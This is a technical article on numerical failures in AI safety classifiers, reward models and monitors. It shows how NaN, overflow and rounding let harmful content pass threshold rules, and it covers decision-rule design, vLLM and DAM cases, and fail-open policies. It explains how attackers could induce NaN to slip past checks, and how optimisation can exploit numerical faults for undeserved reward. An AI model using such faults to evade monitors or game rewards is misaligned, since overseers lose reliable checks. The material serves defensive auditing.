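# Numerical failures in safety classifiers, reward models and monitors

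## Floating-point numbers and the path from input to safety score

Many automated checks on AI systems produce a single number. A safety classifier scores content or actions for harm, and a rule uses the score to allow or block them. A reward model scores another model's outputs, and a training algorithm uses the score as its signal. A monitor scores a running system's behaviour or internal activity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In each case, a few lines of code act on the score without access to the text or activity that was scored.

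Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, which has limited range and precision. When a calculation exceeds those limits, the program normally continues, and it may produce infinity, a special value meaning "not a number", or an ordinary-looking number that is wrong. The rule then acts on that result. A classifier can therefore let everything through, or a reward can favour the wrong behaviour, while every process keeps running and the dashboards show no fault.

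### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point format is a way to store a number in a fixed count of bits as sign, exponent and fraction. The exponent picks a power of two, and the fraction picks a point between that power and the next one up. With m fraction bits, an ordinary number has the value

± 2^E × (1 + F / 2^m)

where E is the integer that the exponent bits encode and F is the integer in the fraction bits. The number 6.5, for example, is 2² × 1.625. In a format with seven fraction bits, F is then 80, because 80/128 = 0.625.

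Most decimal numbers have no exact binary floating-point form. In *Adding Floating-Point Decimals for Fun and Profit*, the blogger betaveros (2026) works through the best-known case, 0.1 + 0.2 in Python. Python replaces 0.1 and 0.2 with the nearest numbers its 64-bit format can hold, then rounds their sum and prints 0.30000000000000004. An error that small rarely changes a decision. But machine-learning systems usually use shorter formats to save memory and time, and these produce errors large enough to see.

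The table lists the five formats that matter here. Its ranges come from *Defined Formats*, in the documentation for gfloat, a software library that models such formats. The gap above 1 is the distance from 1 to the next larger number the format can hold. This distance is named "eps" in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Smallest normal number | Smallest subnormal number |
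|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 | about 1.2 × 10^−38 | about 1.4 × 10^−45 |
| float16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 | about 0.000061 | about 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.0078 | about 1.2 × 10^−38 | about 9.2 × 10^−41 |
| E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | about 0.000061 | about 0.000015 |
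| E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | about 0.0156 | about 0.002 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. float16 is fairly precise, but its largest finite value is 65,504. bfloat16, which came out of Google's Brain research group, has the same exponent size as float32 and so reaches about 3.4 × 10^38, but it has only 7 fraction bits. Higham (2020), in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*, puts its precision at roughly three decimal digits and gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as an example of consecutive bfloat16 numbers. A total of 65,700 would therefore round to 65,536.

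An engineer who converts a model from bfloat16 to float16 to suit a particular chip gains precision but loses nearly all of the range. PyTorch's guide to mixed-precision training warns that most models pretrained in bfloat16 cannot operate within float16's maximum value of 65,504.

The 8-bit formats have few bits for either range or precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa (fraction) bits. It recommended E4M3 for a model's weights and activations, the values that pass between its layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. E4M3 has no infinity and uses most of the bit patterns normally reserved for special values to represent ordinary numbers, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448. Values still usually need rescaling to fit, so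 software multiplies a block of numbers by a factor that brings the largest of them close to the format's maximum, converts them, and divides by the factor afterwards.

E4M3 has only eight values from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would fall between two of them, 0.875 and 0.9375. Few systems would store a final probability in E4M3, and the 2022 proposal assumes that operations on 8-bit inputs produce results in a wider format. The rounding mostly affects a safety score through the weights and activations used to compute it.

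The result of converting a number above 448 to E4M3 depends on a setting. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), the version adopted by the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, requires two conversion modes. In saturating mode, anything too large becomes the format's maximum. In non-saturating mode, it becomes NaN in E4M3 and infinity in E5M2. In *Golden Ruler*, a catalogue of number formats, Vasilev (2026) found both conventions in use for E4M3, with an input of 1000 becoming 448 under one and NaN under the other.

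Under the 2023 specification, saturating mode also converts an incoming infinity to 448. This can hide the error that produced the infinity, and implementers are not required to raise a status flag when it does. The 2022 proposal converted infinity to NaN, which kept a trace of the error.

ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*, part of the documentation of a standard for exchanging models between programs, lists a variant of E4M3 with a similar name, E4M3FNUZ, and a different exponent offset. Software that confuses the two formats turns NaN into a finite number. Reading E4M3 data as E4M3FNUZ turns NaN into 240, the variant's largest finite number, or -240, and halves nearly every other value. Reading E4M3FNUZ data as E4M3 turns NaN into negative zero and doubles nearly every other value.

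### How a number goes bad

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | A result too large for its format, which floating-point arithmetic usually turns into infinity | In float16, 60,000 + 60,000 gives infinity |
| Underflow | A result too close to zero for the format's normal range, which becomes a subnormal number or zero | In float16, 0.0001 × 0.0001 gives 0 |
| Infinity | A special value beyond every finite number, with a plus or a minus sign | 1 / 0 gives plus infinity |
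| NaN | "Not a number", the special value that marks an undefined result | 0 / 0 gives NaN |
| Subnormal number | A very small number below a format's normal range, which some hardware replaces with zero | 0.00001 is subnormal in float16 |
| Saturation | A score stuck at the end of its range, so that different inputs receive the same value | In float32, logits of 20 and 30 both convert to a probability of exactly 1 |
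| Precision loss | The disappearance of small differences when a result is rounded to the nearest number its format can hold | In float32, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 |

The non-finite values are NaN and the two infinities. A logit is the raw score a classifier computes before converting it to a probability.

A calculation can overflow even when its final answer is small enough to represent. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a vector with two entries of 10^20 each. Its length is about 1.4 × 10^20, which is well within float32's range. But the program computes the length by squaring the entries, and 10^40 exceeds the float32 limit, so the sum of squares and its square root both become infinity. The same computation in 64 bits returns the right answer. Overflow can also occur while computing a score that should lie between 0 and 1, because the intermediate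 values are not limited to that range.

Subnormal numbers cause trouble mainly because different hardware handles them differently. According to PyTorch, the matrix instructions for both 16-bit formats on AMD's MI200 processors replace subnormal inputs and outputs with zero. Google's TPU chips do the same whenever they convert a number to bfloat16, according to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*. This can cause errors when a later step takes a logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and zero times minus infinity is NaN. A formula such as p × log p, common in measures of uncertainty, can thus turn a tiny probability into NaN, although the true answer is very nearly zero.

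Precision loss also makes the order of operations matter. The example in the table comes from *Float and integer arithmetic follow two different paradigms*, by a programmer who writes as bug (2026). Doing the subtraction first gives 1, the correct result, instead of 0. Processors that add long lists of numbers in different orders will therefore return slightly different sums. PyTorch does not guarantee that a calculation on one item will match, bit for bit, the same calculation inside a batch.

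### The rules for special values

Nearly all of this behaviour follows a standard, IEEE 754, first published in 1985 and last revised in 2019. Its designers wanted every operation to return a result, so that a program could continue past an overflow or an invalid operation. Each such event also sets a status flag that software can check later. Most large models run on graphics processors, which lack these flags, as Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*. Developers of GPU programs therefore have to write their own checks.

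Two rules matter most for safety scores.

- Arithmetic on NaN generally gives NaN. Adding 1 to it, halving it or averaging it with a thousand good numbers gives NaN again.
- Every ordered comparison with NaN is false. "NaN is at least 0.5" is false, and so is "NaN is less than 0.5". NaN does not even equal itself, which is why programmers can detect it by comparing a value with itself.

Some operations do not propagate NaN. NaN to the power zero is 1. The 2008 version of the standard also defined maximum and minimum operations that return the other operand when one is NaN, so code that keeps the highest of several scores could silently drop the NaN. The 2019 revision replaced those operations.

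The comparison rule is the most dangerous in a safety check, because a check that blocks only when the score reaches a threshold will let NaN pass. Plus infinity is greater than every finite number, so it reaches any threshold and the check blocks. But later arithmetic can turn infinity into a finite number. For example, 1 divided by infinity is 0, and a score of 0 looks like a confident verdict of "harmless".

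bug argues that programmers should stop guarding each step and test once, at the end, whether the result is finite. That works well for NaN, which tends to survive to the last line. It misses an infinity that a division has turned into zero, and it misses precision loss, as the post itself concedes: the 0 in its example is a perfectly finite number.

### Three paths from input to action

The diagram shows where the number sits in each kind of system.

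```
Safety classifier:  content -> logits -> probability -> threshold -> allow or block
Reward model:       output -> scalar reward -> training update -> changed model
Monitor:            behaviour or internal activity -> score -> threshold -> alarm
```

**The classifier path.** Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a common design. A language model reads the content and prepares to answer with one of two words, "safe" or "unsafe". It computes a logit for each. If s is the logit for "safe" and u the logit for "unsafe", a function called softmax converts them to a probability of harm:

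p = e^u / (e^s + e^u)

The rule labels the content unsafe when p reaches a threshold, which the operator can set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If s is 1.0 and u is 0.5, p is about 0.38, so the rule labels the content unsafe at a threshold of 0.3 and safe at 0.5.

Errors can enter at every arrow in the diagram. An activation deep in the model may overflow before any logit exists. In float16, the exponential overflows for logits above about 11.1. The final probability may round to exactly 0 or 1. Short formats are also normal in these systems. Wang and Li compressed a model of 14 billion parameters by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. They report that it kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy. That is reassuring about average performance, but it doesn't show which individual scores moved, and a shift in a score near the threshold can change a decision.

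**The reward path.** Here the number reaches no threshold at all. It goes straight into arithmetic. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, training changes each weight of the model by

step size × reward × gradient

where the gradient points towards making the scored output more likely. If the reward is NaN, the product is NaN for every weight, including those whose gradient is zero. One bad reward can thus destroy a model in a single update. Many algorithms also subtract the average reward of a batch, and then one NaN spoils the whole batch first.

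Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, the documentation of a widely used reinforcement-learning library, describes the same spread of NaNs through training, which can start without a crash. It also shows that the usual warnings can miss a NaN that comes from outside the program, such as from a dataset with missing values. A developer can set NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, to stop the program on an overflow or a division by zero, but adding 1 to an existing NaN triggers no error. The library's examples concern simulated environments, not language-model rewards, but the arithmetic is the same.

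A finite but wrong reward is harder to notice than a model full of NaN, because the weights still look normal while each update makes the wrong output slightly more likely. Saturation has a subtler effect. If a good answer and a better one both receive the maximum reward, the difference between them is zero, so the reward does not push training toward the better one.

*PGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that reads a model's hidden state (its internal activity at a given position) as the model writes. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the monitor computes probabilities for several categories of harm and flags the position if any probability reaches its category's threshold. The thresholds differ between users' queries and the model's responses, and between plain text and text with images. Whoever deploys the system decides whether a flag produces a report, interrupts the output or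 steers it.

A monitor of this type produces hundreds of scores for one answer, though it can score only a sample of positions to save computing time. *PGuard* also supports a cascade, in which the monitor scores all traffic and a slower, more thorough model examines only what the monitor flags. A cascade costs less than running the slower model on everything, but it makes a false zero from the monitor more serious, because the slower model then never receives the content.

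A crash stops the work and leaves a visible error, so operators know the check did not run. When a score is silently wrong, the system applies its decision rule as though the check had worked, and the mistake passes into logs, later decisions and, if the score is a reward, the trained model.

### Accident, search and attack

Most documented cases are accidents caused by ordinary bugs, which are common. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025), a study of the software libraries developers use to build language models, classifies 1,530 reports, or 5.95% of all bug-related issues, as problems with numerical stability and precision. In one report, a user training in mixed precision saw the loss turn to NaN after a few passes through the data.

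Rathnasuriya and colleagues collected 397 confirmed numerical bugs in programs for graphics processors from reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, dated January 2020 to June 2024. Of these bugs, 45.6% produced an error message, 45.1% produced wrong results, and 9.3% slowed the program down. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because the researchers kept only closed reports and a wrong result that nobody notices is never reported.

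Neither study looks at safety models specifically, but wrong results do reach finished applications. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) describes a tumour-detection model that made wrong predictions because of numerical instability.

Training and other kinds of optimisation try many candidates and keep those that score well. If a numerical error gives a candidate an undeserved high score, the process keeps that candidate too and produces more like it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the process representing the error as an error. A fault that affects one input in a million is a minor risk under ordinary traffic, but it can become the usual case when optimisation rewards finding it.

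An attacker deliberately seeks out numerical errors and may control more than the input. Someone who can alter a model file can change the stored weights or their scaling factors. Someone with influence over the hardware may be able to disturb the arithmetic, and a single flipped exponent bit multiplies or divides a number by a power of two. Input validation prevents neither, so an audit has to establish who can write to the model files, who controls the machines, and who can send requests.

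## Deciding what happens when a score is not a number

The team that deploys a safety classifier often writes the final decision rule itself. Meta's guidance for its Llama Guard classifier, which ctdfuji quotes in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, leaves the choice of threshold to the user. With a threshold of 0.8, there are two natural ways to write the rule:

```
Rule A:   if score > 0.8, block;     otherwise allow
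Rule B:   if score <= 0.8, allow;    otherwise block
```

The two rules give the same result for every ordinary number but not for NaN. A NaN score makes both comparisons false, so both programs run their "otherwise" branch, where rule A allows the content and rule B blocks it.

A reviewer should therefore check the action in the last branch, whether a high score means harmful or safe. Some classifiers score safety instead of harm, and "block if the safety score is below 0.2" lets NaN through just as rule A does. A monitor that raises an alarm only when its score exceeds a threshold does not raise one when the score is NaN.

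Rule B has a gap of its own. Minus infinity is less than 0.8, so rule B allows it. It also allows a score of −3, although no probability can be negative. A third rule closes the gap by stating the whole permitted range:

```
Rule C:   if 0 <= score <= 0.8, allow;    otherwise block
```

| Score | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.95 | block | block | block |
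| Plus infinity | block | block | block |
| Minus infinity | allow | allow | block |
| NaN | allow | block | block |

For ordinary numbers, "not greater than 0.8" and "at most 0.8" mean the same thing, so a programmer tidying the code could easily turn rule B back into rule A. GCC can make the same change when compiling with `-ffinite-math-only`, which the popular speed setting `-ffast-math` switches on. This option lets the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur, so it may swap one comparison for the other or delete an explicit test for NaN. A unit test that passes NaN to the compiled rule and expects a block will catch these changes.

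Rule C still records a failed check as a harmful request. That puts a false entry in the user's history and hides the fault from the engineers who could repair it. It is better to give failure its own outcome:

```
if score is not finite, or is outside 0 to 1:   check failed
otherwise, if score <= 0.8:                     allow
otherwise:                                      block
```

The operator can then choose separately what "check failed" does to the request.

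### The temperature checks in vLLM

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, had a version of this mistake in its input checks until June 2026. The flaw is CVE-2026-54235 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It concerned temperature, a number that a user can send with a request to control how randomly the model picks its words.

OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reproduces vLLM's two temperature checks. The first raised any temperature above zero but below 0.01 to 0.01, because very small temperatures can cause NaN or infinity later in the calculation. The second rejected any temperature below zero.

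| Temperature | Is it between 0 and 0.01? | Is it below 0? | Result before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | no | accepted |
| 0.005 | yes | no | raised to 0.01 |
| −1 | no | yes | rejected |
| Minus infinity | no | yes | rejected |
| Plus infinity | no | no | accepted |
| NaN | no | no | accepted |

Minus infinity is below zero, so the second check rejected it. Plus infinity passed because vLLM had no upper limit on temperature. Rejecting temperatures above 10, for example, would have stopped plus infinity but not NaN.

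Both values then reached the code that picks words on the graphics processor, where they could crash the worker process and degrade the service for everyone using it. MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the official CVE record, dated 22 June, lists a low impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. Neither entry mentions a content filter letting anything through. But if an operator were running a safety classifier on vLLM, a crashed worker would return no score, and the calling program would have to handle the missing result.

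The record rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10, or medium, on version 4 of the usual severity scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 6.5 under version 3, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026) gives 5.3 under version 3.1. These scores don't apply to a safety rule with the same mistake, because the result there would be a wrong decision instead of a crash.

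Version 0.23.1rc0 fixed the flaw by adding a check that rejects any non-finite temperature, just before the check for negative values. GitLab's entry still listed no solution on 11 July, almost three weeks after MITRE had published the fixed version's number. Anyone checking whether a system is up to date should consult more than one database.

The repaired file in vLLM also applies rule C to an input, using a check that needs no separate test for NaN. The code raises an error `if not 0.0 < top_p <= 1.0`, where `top_p` is a setting that restricts the model to its more probable words. If `top_p` is NaN, the comparison is false, so `not` makes the condition true and the code rejects the value.

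### The guards in DAM

The developers of the Detachable Action Monitor (DAM) found the mistake in their own safety checks. DAM is research software that sits between a learned control program and a robot's hardware. It passes each proposed action, adjusts it to stay within limits, or rejects it.

DAM's *Adversarial Testing* lists five guards that used to return PASS when their inputs contained NaN. They covered joint positions, joint speeds, zones the robot must not enter, orientation, and the speed of movement through space. Each checked in some form whether a value exceeded a limit, which is never true of NaN. The developers changed all five to treat any non-finite input as a violation. DAM normally moves an excessive joint position or speed back to the nearest limit, but it can't do this with NaN, which has no nearest limit.

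The project now tests these cases on every proposed code change and blocks the change if an unsafe input gets a PASS. Tests with randomly generated inputs were still only planned. If a guard crashes or times out, DAM counts that as at least a rejection, and it follows the most restrictive decision among all the guards. DAM's *Safety Model* calls this principle "fail-to-reject".

DAM's *Guards Reference* documents one exception, the guard that watches motor temperature and current, which returns PASS if the hardware supplies no status. A system can therefore handle corrupt data and missing data in opposite ways, so an auditor has to ask about both. All of this is the project's own account, and its developers describe DAM as experimental and not certified for safety.

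### The closest case in a content filter

There appears to be no public report of an AI text or image filter that passed harmful content because of NaN and was then repaired. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because under rule A the request goes through, and companies seldom publish the causes of such faults. For example, OpenAI announced in *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023) that its content-scoring service was giving wrong results, and restored an earlier version the next day. OpenAI gave no cause in the notice, so the incident can't be counted as a NaN failure.

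The nearest documented case involves SpamAssassin, an email filter that adds up points from many rules and marks a message as spam when the total reaches a threshold. Verheyen (2008), in *problem with spam scoring not counted correctly*, reported spam getting through although its points were high enough. In a follow-up message he posted the filter's report on one such email. Six rules had together contributed 8.7 points, more than twice his threshold of 4.0, and a seventh had contributed NaN. The filter marked the email as not spam and printed a total of 3.9, which looked like an ordinary score just below the threshold.

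A user first reported NaN scores in 2004, but closed the report after the developers could not reproduce them. The report was reopened after Verheyen's messages. SpamAssassin's *Use of customized header yields "nan" for _HITS_ variable* traces one NaN to a rule that adjusts a message's score using the sender's history. The NaN probably originated in a fault in the virtual machine running Verheyen's filter, which corrupted floating-point values. The NaN scores stopped after he installed a newer kernel.

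The developers changed the filter anyway, since an add-on could produce a NaN even on working hardware. The new code ignores a NaN contribution, prints a warning and keeps the other points. It also keeps NaN out of the database of senders and resets any record that already contains one. Otherwise, one bad calculation could have corrupted the score of every later message from the same sender.

Ignoring the broken rule worked for Verheyen's emails because the remaining rules were enough to identify them as spam. This would fail if the broken rule provided the only strong evidence of spam. A safety filter with a single classifier has no other score to fall back on.

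### How NaN becomes an ordinary value

A finite-number test just before the decision can miss a NaN, because several common operations may already have replaced it with an ordinary value.

For example, suppose a system runs two classifiers and uses Python's built-in `max` to pick the higher score. `max` keeps its first argument unless a later one is greater. If the first classifier returns NaN and the second returns 0.95, the result is NaN, and rule A allows content that a working classifier scored as harmful. If the first returns 0.2 and the second returns NaN, the result is 0.2, which hides the second classifier's failure.

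Programmers also use `max` and `min` to keep a score between 0 and 1. Three ways of writing that step give the same answer for every ordinary number and three different answers for NaN:

| Python expression | Result when the score is NaN |
|---|---|
| `min(max(score, 0.0), 1.0)` | NaN |
| `min(1.0, max(0.0, score))` | 0.0 |
| `max(0.0, min(1.0, score))` | 1.0 |

With the second version, a failed check passes rules A, B and C. Numerical libraries let the programmer choose whether to return NaN or ignore it when one input is NaN. According to NumPy's documentation, `maximum` returns NaN if either input is NaN, while `fmax` returns the other input. The 2019 revision of IEEE 754 makes the same distinction between `maximum` and `maximumNumber`.

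Averages can drop a NaN as well. NumPy's `mean` returns NaN if any item is NaN, but `nanmean` leaves those items out, as the data-analysis library pandas does by default. Suppose a program splits a long document into four parts that score 0.1, 0.2, NaN and 0.3. The average without the NaN is 0.2, which doesn't show that one part went unchecked. Sums can be worse, because NumPy's `nansum` and pandas' default `sum` both return 0 if every item is NaN. Dropping NaN from an average of rewards also changes what a model learns.

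A classifier that reports a label instead of a score usually picks the label with the highest logit using argmax, which returns that label's position in a list. If any logits are NaN, NumPy's `argmax` returns the position of the first one. If all of them are NaN, that is position 0, so a classifier whose label list begins with "safe" will report "safe". Testing whether the result is finite won't catch this failure, because a position is always a whole number. The related function `nanargmax` raises an error when every value is NaN.

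Some programs deliberately replace non-finite values. By default, PyTorch's `nan_to_num` replaces NaN with 0 and positive infinity with the largest finite number the format can hold. This may be sensible inside some calculations, but if a final harm score is NaN, replacing it with 0 marks the content as harmless.

Programs often exchange scores as JSON, a text format whose standard (RFC 8259) does not permit NaN or infinity. JavaScript's standard conversion function replaces them with `null`, meaning "no value". If the receiving program is also in JavaScript, its comparison operators treat `null` as 0, so rules A, B and C all allow the request. In Python the same comparison raises an error, and the outcome depends on the code that handles it. Python's own JSON writer produces the invalid text `NaN` by default, but raises an error if the programmer sets `allow_nan=False`.

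Converting a NaN score to a whole number is also unsafe, because the C language leaves the result undefined. On common Intel and AMD processors, a 32-bit conversion typically gives −2,147,483,648, which is below any threshold. The PostgreSQL database treats NaN as greater than every other number so that it can sort a column. A search of the logs for scores above 0.8 will therefore include the NaN cases, which an auditor could mistake for blocked requests when rule A had allowed them.

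The remedy is to test the logits before any code combines, rounds or sends them, and to pass on a separate status field showing whether the check completed or failed, so later programs don't have to infer a failure from the number. Where several classifiers examine the same content, the system can turn each score into a decision first and apply the most restrictive one, as DAM does with its guards, so a NaN from one classifier cannot cancel another's decision to block.

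Confirming that a check exists is not enough, because the check may do too little. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. In 82% of them the program had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers had identified for that call. The researchers triggered 38 of the resulting faults in running systems, and a small code change that enforced the missing requirement stopped all 38. The study covers model replies in general, not numerical errors, but a check that lets NaN through has the same kind of gap.

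### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it allows a request when its check does not work, and fails closed if it blocks the request. Many systems fail open by default. For instance, the mail server maddy ignores the error if it cannot reach its spam filter.

If a service handles 10 million requests a day and one check in 100,000 returns NaN, 100 checks fail each day. Failing open lets those 100 requests through unchecked, while failing closed blocks them, nearly all wrongly.

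Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that harmful requests are no more likely than others to produce NaN. Among the 100 unchecked requests there will be one harmful request every ten days on average. Let h be the share of harmful requests among the failed checks, M the cost of letting one harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking one harmless request. Failing closed costs less when

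h × M > (1 − h) × B

With h at 0.001, failing closed makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 999 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That is probably not true of a filter for mild profanity, so failing open is defensible there. The ratio could easily be higher than 999 for a check on an agent about to delete a company's records.

The calculation changes if an attacker can produce NaN on purpose. If the attacker sends 5,000 harmful requests that all make the check fail, a service that fails open lets all 5,000 through. The harmful share of failed checks, h, is then about 0.98, since only 100 of the 5,100 failures are accidents. Failing closed does less harm unless wrongly blocking a request is about 50 times as bad as missing a harmful one. An operator who cannot rule out deliberate failures should fail closed, even if accidental failures are very rare.

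The usual objection to failing closed is that it allows denial of service, because an attacker who can break the check can also stop the system from working. How much this matters depends on whose requests fail. If a request produces NaN only for itself, the attacker has blocked only his own request. Other users are affected when the failure spreads, for example through a shared batch, a stored record like those in SpamAssassin's sender database, or a crash like the one in vLLM. They are also affected if the attacker can put the content that triggers the failure in a web page or document that many users' agents read.

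The objection is strong in those cases. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict when it limited how long a guard model could reason. Failing open let unsafe actions through, and failing closed denied service to legitimate users. Failing open does not solve the problem, though, because it gives the same attacker a way past the check. It is better to contain the failure by scoring the failed request again, separately from its batch, and slowing down any account that causes too many failures.

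Scoring the request again in higher precision is also a compromise between the two policies. A calculation that overflowed in float16 will often return a finite score in float32. The second attempt has to start from the original input, because converting a NaN to a wider format only gives another NaN. The service applies its normal rule if the new score is finite and otherwise keeps the request blocked.

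Repeating a failed calculation at higher precision normally adds little computing. If the repeat takes ten times as much computing as the first attempt, repeating 100 of 10 million daily requests adds 0.01% to the total. But if an attacker makes one request in ten fail, the repeats double the total. The service therefore needs a fixed limit on repeats and should block any failed requests beyond it. Higher precision also won't help if the model file contains NaN or the program divides zero by zero, since the second attempt will fail in the same way.

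Some systems can defer the decision. *problem with rspam* (Haywood, 2025) discusses a log in which the spam filter Rspamd gave up on a message after about eight seconds, set its score to NaN and forced a "soft reject", which temporarily defers the message. Rspamd didn't use the threshold, so it didn't matter how NaN compares with it. Deferral suits email because a sending server normally tries again later, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer would experience it as a block. Haywood suggested that the user who had posted the log try switching the setting off, which is an easy way to lose a cautious default.

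In physical systems, blocking every action can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that take instructions from a language model. The gate rejects ordinary actions whenever its own checks raise an error, even though this makes the robot less available. To keep the robot from getting stuck in a dangerous position, the operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for human help. These actions have their own narrow rules. The robot must never carry out the model's raw instruction merely because the gate has crashed.

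### Classifying the fault in an audit

Auditors classify their findings using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software mistake. Several of its entries fit the failures above.

| Entry | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1287 | Improper Validation of Specified Type of Input | vLLM accepts a temperature of NaN |
| CWE-754 | Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions | A rule uses a score without testing whether it is finite |
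| CWE-636 | Not Failing Securely ("Failing Open") | A failed check leads to "allow" |
| CWE-681 | Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types | A NaN score becomes a large negative whole number |
| CWE-1339 | Insufficient Precision or Accuracy of a Real Number | Rounding moves a score across the threshold |

MITRE's record lists the vLLM flaw under CWE-1287. This is a loose fit because NaN is a valid floating-point value, so a program that checks only the type will accept it. A safety rule that lets NaN through should usually be classified under both CWE-754, for the missing test, and CWE-636, for the permissive last branch, because these are separate mistakes and developers may fix one without the other.

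## Keeping classifier scores within range and precise enough

A decision rule that treats NaN as a failed check limits the damage, but the request still has no verdict. Many of these failures start in the last few lines of code that convert logits into a probability, and rewriting those lines prevents most of them.

### Softmax

Suppose a guard model (a language model used as a safety classifier) gives "unsafe" a logit of 12 and "safe" a logit of 3. Softmax uses e^12, which is about 162,755, and e^3, which is about 20. The largest finite number in float16 is 65,504, so e^12 becomes infinity. This overflow affects the content with the highest harm logits, and it makes the probability of harm infinity divided by infinity, or NaN, which rule A would allow.

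Subtracting the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials fixes this. It divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the exact answer stays the same. The logits become 0 and −9, their exponentials are 1 and 0.00012, and the probability is 1/1.00012, or 0.9999. No exponential can now exceed 1, and the sum can't be zero because it always includes a 1.

The table compares the two methods when every step runs in float16.

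| Logit for "safe" | Logit for "unsafe" | Correct probability of harm | Plain softmax | Largest logit subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.9999 | NaN | 1 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10.75 | 11 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| −25 | −20 | 0.99 | NaN | 0.99 |

The two zeros are more worrying than the NaNs because they are finite and lie between 0 and 1, so they pass every check in the previous section. In the third row, neither exponential overflows, but their sum does, so the division gives 0. In the last row, both exponentials underflow to zero, which gives 0/0. The 1 in the first row is only a rounding error, since float16 has no number between 0.9995 and 1.

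Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, proved that subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating loses almost no accuracy. They found that functions in SciPy, R and MATLAB already do this, so the risk is mostly in handwritten code, such as a short script that picks out two logits and exponentiates them directly.

A popular variant of softmax avoids division by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exponentials from each logit, then taking the exponential of the result. It is usually less accurate, because a rounding error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the probability. For example, if both logits are 12, each probability should be 0.5, but in float16 the variant gives about 0.499, so a rule that blocks content at 0.5 or above would allow it.

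A program may also apply softmax to the model's entire vocabulary instead of to two words. Suppose, after the subtraction, the top word has an exponential of 1 and 100,000 other words have 0.0001 each. The sum is 11, so the top word's probability is 0.09. But in float16, 1 + 0.0001 rounds back to 1, so a program that starts with the largest term and adds the others one at a time gets a sum of 1 and a probability of 1. Blanchard and colleagues note that their worst-case guarantee for float16 becomes useless at about 2,000 terms, although errors typically grow much more slowly. Keeping the running sum in float32 solves the problem.

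Subtracting the maximum logit does not fix a logit that is already infinite, because infinity minus infinity is NaN. NaN is the right result, since an overflow deeper in the model has already destroyed the information.

### Logarithms of probabilities

Programs use logarithms when they combine many probabilities. If a monitor multiplies 50 probabilities of 0.1, the product is 10^−50, which float32 rounds to zero. The sum of their logarithms is about −115, which is well within float32's range.

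The logarithm has to come straight from the logits. Taking softmax first and the logarithm second fails when the probability underflows. With logits of 12 and −8 in float16, the smaller probability is about 0.000000002, which becomes 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The safe form, with a for the largest logit, is

log p_i = (x_i − a) − log(sum of e^(x_j − a) over all j)

This gives −20, which is correct to eight digits.

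The last logarithm can also lose precision. For logits of 12 and 3, its input is 1.00012, which float16 rounds to 1, so the result is 0 instead of 0.00012. Most numerical libraries have a function called `log1p` that takes the small part, 0.00012, and returns the logarithm of 1 plus that number without forming the sum. Blanchard and colleagues therefore leave the largest term out of the sum and pass the rest to `log1p`.

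The log1p function also helps when a program needs the logarithm of a difference, such as the log probability of any answer other than "safe". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) rewrites log(e^a − e^b) as a + log1p(−e^(b − a)). Computing 1 − p first is risky because p may have rounded to 1.

### Division

Scores often involve a division outside softmax. A program may average harm scores over the words of an answer, or divide the weight of the flagged passages by the total weight. To avoid dividing by zero, programmers commonly add a small constant to the denominator. This works if the denominator is never negative, is normally much larger than the constant, and a result near zero is acceptable when it vanishes. Otherwise it can fail in several ways:

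- The constant may itself round to zero. A popular choice, 0.00000001, is below the smallest number float16 can hold.
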